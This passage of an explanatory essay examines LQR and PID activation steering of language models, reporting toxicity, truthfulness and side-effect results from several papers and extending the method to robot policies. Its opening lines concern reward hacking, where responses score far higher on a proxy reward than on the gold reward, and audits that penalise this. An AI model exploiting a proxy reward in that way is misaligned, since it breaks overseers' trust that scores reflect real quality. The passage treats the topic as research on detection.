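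Random audits did better, raising the figure to 71%. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for a random fifth of the responses, and penalised those whose proxy reward was far higher than their gold reward. This method requires a source of judgement that is more reliable than the reward model and available throughout training.

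## LQR applied to the internal activations of language models

RLHF builds an operator's objective into a language model during training. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) instead uses LQR to correct a trained model's activations while it generates text, leaving its weights unchanged. The network's layers are the time steps, the activations at each layer are the state, and the control inputs are vectors added to those activations.

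A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token by an *activation*, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer adds to the activation, partly through *attention*, which brings in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the activation of the final token determines the probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

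*Activation steering* adds a vector to the activations during this process to change what the model writes. It relies on the observation that many features of text, such as toxicity or a topic, correspond roughly to directions in activation space. The simplest method, activation addition, moves the activations a fixed amount along such a direction, even if the text already has the feature. In control terms it is open loop, because the size of the change doesn't depend on any measurement of the activations.

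### The feature direction and the setpoint

Let zₖ be the final token's activation at layer k, and φₖ the function that the layer computes. With steering,

zₖ₊₁ = φₖ(zₖ) + uₖ.

To find a direction for toxicity, Skifstad and colleagues run the model on benign prompts and on toxic ones, average the activations of each group at every layer, and subtract the toxic mean from the benign mean. The difference has a length μₖ and a direction vₖ, a vector of length 1. The product βₖ = vₖᵀzₖ then measures how far an activation extends in the benign direction. They call it the feature strength, and its setpoint is

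βₖ\* = λμₖ.

The operator chooses one number, λ, for all layers. Activations differ greatly in size between layers, so the factor μₖ adapts the setpoint to each one.

λ is harder to interpret than it looks. The average benign activation has a strength of μₖ plus whatever strength the average toxic activation has. If the latter is 0.5μₖ, the average benign prompt already sits at 1.5μₖ, and a controller with λ = 1 would push it towards the toxic side. The same λ can also have different effects on different features. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and church at once, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share that mentioned football from 14% to 90%, and the share that mentioned church from 2% to 62%.

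### From Jacobians to a steering law

The layers are nonlinear, so the design starts by linearising each of them around the average benign activation. The result is the layer's *Jacobian* Aₖ, a matrix that gives the change in each output number per unit change in each input number. The plant is then linear, with different coefficients at each step, and has a fixed end. As in any LQR problem with a deadline, the designer works backwards from a penalty on the final state:

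Sₖ = AₖᵀSₖ₊₁Aₖ − AₖᵀSₖ₊₁(Sₖ₊₁ + R)⁻¹Sₖ₊₁Aₖ + Q

Kₖ = (Sₖ₊₁ + R)⁻¹Sₖ₊₁Aₖ.

If each layer had a single number as its state, with A and all the weights equal to 1, the last gain would be 0.5, the one before it 0.6, and earlier ones would approach 0.618. The steering law is

uₖ = (βₖ\* − vₖᵀzₖ) Kₖvₖ.

The term in brackets is the shortfall in feature strength, which the controller measures at each layer. The vector Kₖvₖ is fixed, so at a given layer the controller always pushes in the same direction and only the size of the push varies.

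That direction follows from the formula for Kₖ. Aₖvₖ is the change in the layer's output when its input contains one more unit of the feature. When R is close to zero, control effort is penalized very little and Kₖ is almost equal to Aₖ, so the law adds nearly the change in output that the layer would have produced if the activation had been at its setpoint. A larger R shrinks this correction. Activation addition, by contrast, pushes along the feature direction itself, without accounting for how the layers transform it.

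Calculating Jacobians is slow, so Skifstad and colleagues calculate the gains once and reuse them for every prompt and token. On a consumer graphics card, Llama-3-8B produced 34 tokens per second with this steering and 47 without it.

### How linear the layers are

Reusing the gains makes sense only if a layer's Jacobian is similar across inputs. Attention makes this doubtful, because the next activation also depends on earlier tokens. The final token's activation is therefore not a complete state, and differences between prompts appear as errors in the plant model.

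Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared the directions in which each produces its largest outputs, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about one topic, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. The patterns were similar in Qwen2.5-3B and two Llama models. Prompts from one source, such as computer code or law, gave more similar Jacobians than mixtures of code with Japanese or adversarial prompts, though the mixtures still gave some similarity.

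The similarity score does not capture which inputs produce the large outputs, or the overall size and sign of the Jacobian, all of which matter to a controller. If each layer's activation were a single number, slopes of 0.5 and −5 would score a perfect 1, but a controller designed for one would fail on the other.

Their tracking tests are more direct. They recorded the activations for one prompt, ran the model on a different prompt, and used LQR to pull the second set of activations towards the first. In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the error stayed below a bound calculated from the linear model and an estimate of its inaccuracy. Tracking also stayed stable when LQR steered the activations for a Japanese prompt towards those for a code prompt, but the bound became much looser.

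*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates a different kind of linearity by constructing, for each input, a linear map that reproduces the model's output. This does not support reusing gains, because a controller needs the slope, which such a map may not match. For example, x³ equals x² times x, so multiplying by 4 reproduces its output at x = 2, but its slope there is 12.

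Other measurements suggest that a controller benefits from knowing the Jacobians. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly cancels what the previous one wrote. The next layer removes some directions almost entirely and reinforces others by about half. A steering vector along a cancelled direction has little effect, and the Jacobian can show this in advance. The cancellation grew almost linearly as the earlier layer's contribution was scaled from zero to double its normal size, but weakened beyond that, so a linear model may mispredict the effect of strong steering.

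### Toxicity, truthfulness and side effects

For the toxicity tests, Skifstad and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit offensive text, repeated this five times, and used a classifier to label the continuations. To check for side effects, they measured *perplexity* and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns the text low probability, which often means that the text reads badly. Each cell gives the value without steering, then with LQR.

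| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% → 0.18% | 8.95 → 12.26 | 54.5% → 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.40% → 0.12% | 8.96 → 22.35 | 66.5% → 65.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 6.74 → 8.35 | 66.0% → 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72% → 0.22% | 8.61 → 8.83 | 82.5% → 82.8% |

The paper describes the reduction in toxic outputs as about 30-fold to over 50-fold, but it was 17-fold for Qwen2.5-32B and fivefold for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model. It also calls the increases in perplexity minimal, which fits Qwen2.5-32B better than the small models. On Gemma-2-2B, perplexity rose by 37%. A simpler method, which adds the mean difference at each layer after allowing for the steering at earlier layers, cut toxic outputs on that model to 0.50% without raising perplexity, so an operator might reasonably prefer it.

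Improving truthfulness had larger side effects in some models. The test set, TruthfulQA, contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. On Llama-3-8B, the score rose from 46.2 to 63.6 with no loss on MMLU. The larger Qwen models gained more but lost over seven points on MMLU. The table includes the strongest rival for each, either ODESteer (another steering method) or a PID controller with the same setpoint as LQR.

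| Model | Method | Truthfulness score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 53.2 | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ODESteer | 71.6 | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LQR | 76.3 | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 55.3 | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | PID | 78.5 | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | LQR | 84.7 | 75.4% |

LQR scored highest on truthfulness but reduced general knowledge the most. Part of its truthfulness gain may also be specific to the test. The truthful direction came from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, which asks the same questions as the open-ended version used for scoring. Skifstad and colleagues do not mention using different questions for each.

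As expected, raising Q reduced toxicity at every λ, but the text soon became repetitive and then incoherent. Raising the penalty on the final state did the same to a lesser degree. Skifstad and colleagues chose Q, R and the final penalty by trial and error on the toxicity task and reused them for truthfulness and for steering towards topics. Bryson's rule can't supply starting values here because nobody knows the largest acceptable deviation of an activation. R limits the size of the added vectors, but the cost function has no term for the damage to the text that the operator cares about.

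### Comparison with PID steering

*PID control*, the most common kind of feedback in industry, adds three corrections: a proportional term based on the present error, an integral term based on the sum of past errors, and a derivative term based on the latest change in the error. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, point out that activation addition and several related methods contain only the proportional term. Proportional control alone leaves a lasting error when a disturbance persists. For example, if each layer passes an error on unchanged and adds 0.1 to it, and the controller removes half of the incoming error, the error settles at 0.2. An integral term keeps growing until the error is gone, but it tends to cause overshoot, which the derivative term reduces.

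LQR's steering law is also purely proportional, so this criticism applies to it. In the same example, a gain of 0.618 leaves an error of 0.16. An operator can compensate by setting λ higher than the desired strength, but λ can then no longer be read as the target.

Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated the three behaviours in an untrained network of 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B. They also proved that errors stay bounded when the disturbances do, provided that

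q + Mh < 1,

where M bounds how much any layer can amplify an error, q bounds the amplification that remains after the proportional correction, and h is the integral gain. This is a strict condition. With no proportional term, q equals M, so every layer would have to shrink every error. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated exact Jacobians for three language models and found directions that grow at every depth. If Gemma-2-2B is similar, the theorem does not cover the settings without a proportional term that Nguyen and colleagues tried on it, although some of those settings reduced toxicity.

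In its developers' tests, PID steering cut toxic outputs from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama-3-8B, with small losses on MMLU. Skifstad and colleagues got similar results on these models but found no benefit on Qwen2.5-14B. They also object that PID steering isn't feedback in the full sense, because it calculates its vectors beforehand from average activations and adds the same ones for every prompt, so it can't respond to an unusual prompt.

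They therefore built the PID version, shown in the truthfulness table, that measures the feature strength as the model runs. PID moves the activations further than LQR at the same λ, so comparing the two at equal λ is misleading. For each model and method, the next table instead uses the tested λ that brought toxicity closest to 1% on a set of highly toxic prompts. Each cell also gives the share of word pairs in the output that are distinct, which falls when text becomes repetitive.

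| Model | Distinct pairs, no steering | LQR: toxicity, distinct pairs | PID: toxicity, distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.8%, 0.48 | 1.0%, 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 1.0%, 0.56 | 0.4%, 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.63 | 2.0%, 0.59 | 1.2%, 0.33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 1.3%, 0.55 | 0.7%, 0.27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.65 | 1.5%, 0.56 | 1.0%, 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 0.0%, 0.76 | 1.0%, 0.70 |

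LQR kept the text more varied than PID did on four models, by a wide margin on two, while PID did slightly better on both Gemma models. But distinct pairs are a weak measure of quality, since random words would score very high. In the main toxicity test, PID raised the share of distinct pairs on Qwen2.5-3B from 0.67 to 0.84 while perplexity rose from 9 to 376.

### What the tracking theorem covers

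Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on the tracking error. The deviation at layer k is at most the starting deviation after the intermediate layers transform it, plus the accumulated effects of two errors. The first arises because the average activations do not exactly follow the model's own dynamics, and the second because the layers are not exactly linear. The second error is at most ½Lₖ‖δz‖² at each layer, where δz is the deviation and Lₖ measures the layer's curvature.

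Suppose each layer's activation is a single number, the linear closed loop halves the deviation at each layer, L is 1 and the first error is zero. The bound on the next deviation is then 0.5δ + 0.5δ², which is smaller than δ only if δ is below 1. The theorem therefore guarantees a smaller deviation only near the path, much like a region of attraction. It also requires the true Lₖ, but Skifstad and colleagues used the largest value they saw in a sample of runs, which a prompt outside that sample could exceed.

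The theorem's proof and the tracking tests also concern a different controller from the one used for steering. In that controller, the action responds to the whole deviation of the activation from the average path, which gives the closed loop Aₖ − Kₖ. The steering law responds only to the feature strength, and its closed loop is Aₖ − Kₖvₖvₖᵀ. It leaves all deviations at right angles to vₖ uncorrected, and one that grows by 10% per layer would be 21 times as large after 32 layers. This restriction is sensible for steering, because the other directions carry what the text is about, and correcting them too would pull every prompt towards the average benign one.

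The theorem gives no gain or phase margin, and the standard ones do not carry over. Layers are discrete steps, for which LQR has no universal margin even when the plant is linear. A pass through the model also has a fixed number of layers, so asymptotic stability, which concerns what happens as time goes to infinity, does not apply. What matters is how large an error gets by the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that disturbances at the first layer end up in about seven effective directions out of 4,096. They trace this mainly to *non-normal* Jacobians, which can amplify a disturbance a great deal even when their eigenvalues suggest decay. The linear system

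x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 10x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂

is stable, but a disturbance of 1 in x₂ becomes 10 in x₁ after one step and takes eight steps to fall below its original size. In a short network, the transient may be all that happens.

### The loop through the generated text

Stability does matter in a second loop, where each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. This can go on for thousands of tokens. Skifstad and colleagues leave this loop out of the plan. They measure the feature strength again on every pass and suggest that an extended plan could treat the choice of tokens as a disturbance.

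A disturbance in this sense does not depend on the controller's actions, but the next tokens do. Suppose a model tends to exaggerate the tone of its own text, so that without steering the feature would be 1.5 times as strong on each pass as on the one before, and steering closes half the gap between that strength and the setpoint β\*. If the strength on one pass is b, the strength on the next is 0.75b + 0.5β\*. The strength then settles at twice the setpoint, even though steering halves the gap on every pass. If the factor were 2.5 instead of 1.5, the strength would grow without limit in this linear model.

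*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers a model's fiction between calm and stormy prose, adjusting the steering strength as the text proceeds. Moving from calm to storm was easy, but returning to calm was harder. This may reflect a feedback loop in which the stormy text already written kept the model in that tone, though the two directions could also differ in effectiveness for other reasons.

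### Reaching the setpoint without changing the behaviour

Feature strength is a proxy for the behaviour the operator wants, much like a reward model's score in RLHF, so a controller can reach the setpoint exactly without producing that behaviour. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports an extreme case in Gemma-2-2B. In the model's middle layer, a small neural network could detect all five families of factual concepts tested, but the model's output stage could not decode them linearly from that layer, and steering there had no effect. Perfect tracking at the middle layer would not have revealed this failure, though LQR steering may avoid it because it acts at every layer.

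The direction may also represent the behaviour poorly, which no choice of Q and R can fix. An average difference exists for any two sets of prompts, even if the individual differences point in many directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better the more closely these individual differences agreed. An operator can check how closely they agree before designing a controller.

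### A gain-margin test for steering

A gain test is useful for a steered model because a Jacobian of the wrong magnitude has a similar effect to a weak motor, even though the software adds exactly the vector that the control law specifies. The designer would keep λ and the gains fixed, multiply every uₖ by a factor g, ranging from perhaps 0.25 to 4, and run the model on prompts not used in the design. At each layer, the designer would record the error in feature strength and the distance from the unsteered activation, then have the model generate a few hundred tokens and measure toxicity, perplexity and MMLU score.

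Errors cannot diverge to infinity in a finite network, so the designer has to define failure beforehand, for example as a larger final error than without steering, or a 20% rise in perplexity. In the one-number example with a gain of 0.618, for instance, the loop is stable for g up to 3.24. At g = 3.3 it is unstable, but an error grows by a factor of only 3.5 over 32 layers, compared with 126 at g = 3.5.

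Scaling one layer at a time would show whether the tolerance depends on a few sensitive layers. The designer should also change the direction Kₖvₖ slightly, because scaling by a common factor doesn't test errors of direction, which caused the failures in imitation learning. Repeating the test with longer texts would include the feedback through the generated tokens.

The published sweeps of λ are a partial substitute for sweeps of g. When the measured strength is small compared with the setpoint, doubling λ has nearly the same effect as doubling g. Otherwise, the effects differ, because λ moves the setpoint and g changes how strongly the controller corrects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) swept the strength of open-loop steering on the more recent Qwen3.6-27B and found that uniform steering made the text less coherent at higher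 strengths.

### Robot policies that predict the scene

A *world action model* is a robot policy that predicts how the scene will change as well as choosing actions. It builds on a video generator, which starts from random noise and removes it over several passes through its layers. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) steered three such models in simulated tasks, such as putting two objects in a basket. They measured success by whether the robot completed the task, which is a more direct measure than a toxicity classifier's output.

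The activations of these models have too many dimensions for ordinary LQR. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) addresses this by keeping only the part of the activation that lies in a small subspace, and Hong and colleagues adapted this method. They chose 64 dimensions that capture most of the difference between good and bad runs and solved a separate LQR problem for each denoising pass. The penalty on control effort rises as the robot proceeds, so the steering fades.

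The linearity check disturbed the activations at random and compared the layer's actual output with the linear prediction. The two agreed closely in direction and size. But the comparison used the whole output, and the disturbance may leave most of that unchanged. For example, if the undisturbed output is 1, the true change 0.05 and the predicted change 0.10, the outputs differ by only about 5% even though the predicted change is twice the true one. A second check found that the reduced Jacobians respond to much the same input directions for different tasks, which is better support for reusing the gains than the similarity score for language models.

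The tests moved the camera, changed the gripper's starting position, or added noise to the camera image. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Model | Disturbance | No steering | Activation addition | LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Moved camera | 46 | 49 | 59 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper position | 61 | 63 | 73 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 27 | 67 | 59 |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper position | 66 | 66 | 72 |
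| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 16 | 43 | 49 |
| LingBot-VA | Moved camera | 48 | 41 | 51 |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper position | 72 | 72 | 75 |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59 | 38 | 56 |

LQR did better than no steering in seven of the eight rows. Its advantage over activation addition is less certain. For Cosmos-Policy, each average comes from 150 runs, and none of the three differences between the two methods reaches two standard errors. Activation addition produced the largest average gain in the table, 41 percentage points against image noise.

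Neither method helped LingBot-VA much, as Hong and colleagues had predicted. Before steering, they tested how well a flat boundary could separate the activations of good and bad runs in three dimensions. It separated them well in many tasks for the other two models but poorly for LingBot-VA. Across tasks and models, steering tended to help more where the separation was better. When LingBot-VA was steered against image noise, activation addition cut the success rate by 21 points and LQR cut it by three. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since LQR adjusts its steering to the measured error.

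Hong and colleagues also ran something close to the gain test, but only for activation addition. On Cosmos-Policy with image noise, average success peaked at 67% at a strength of 0.1. It fell to 51% at half that strength and 33% at one and a half times, and every run failed at double. Activation addition therefore does much better with a push that is too weak than with one that is too strong. If feedback makes LQR less sensitive, LQR should work over a wider range of strengths, but they did not report the same sweep for it.
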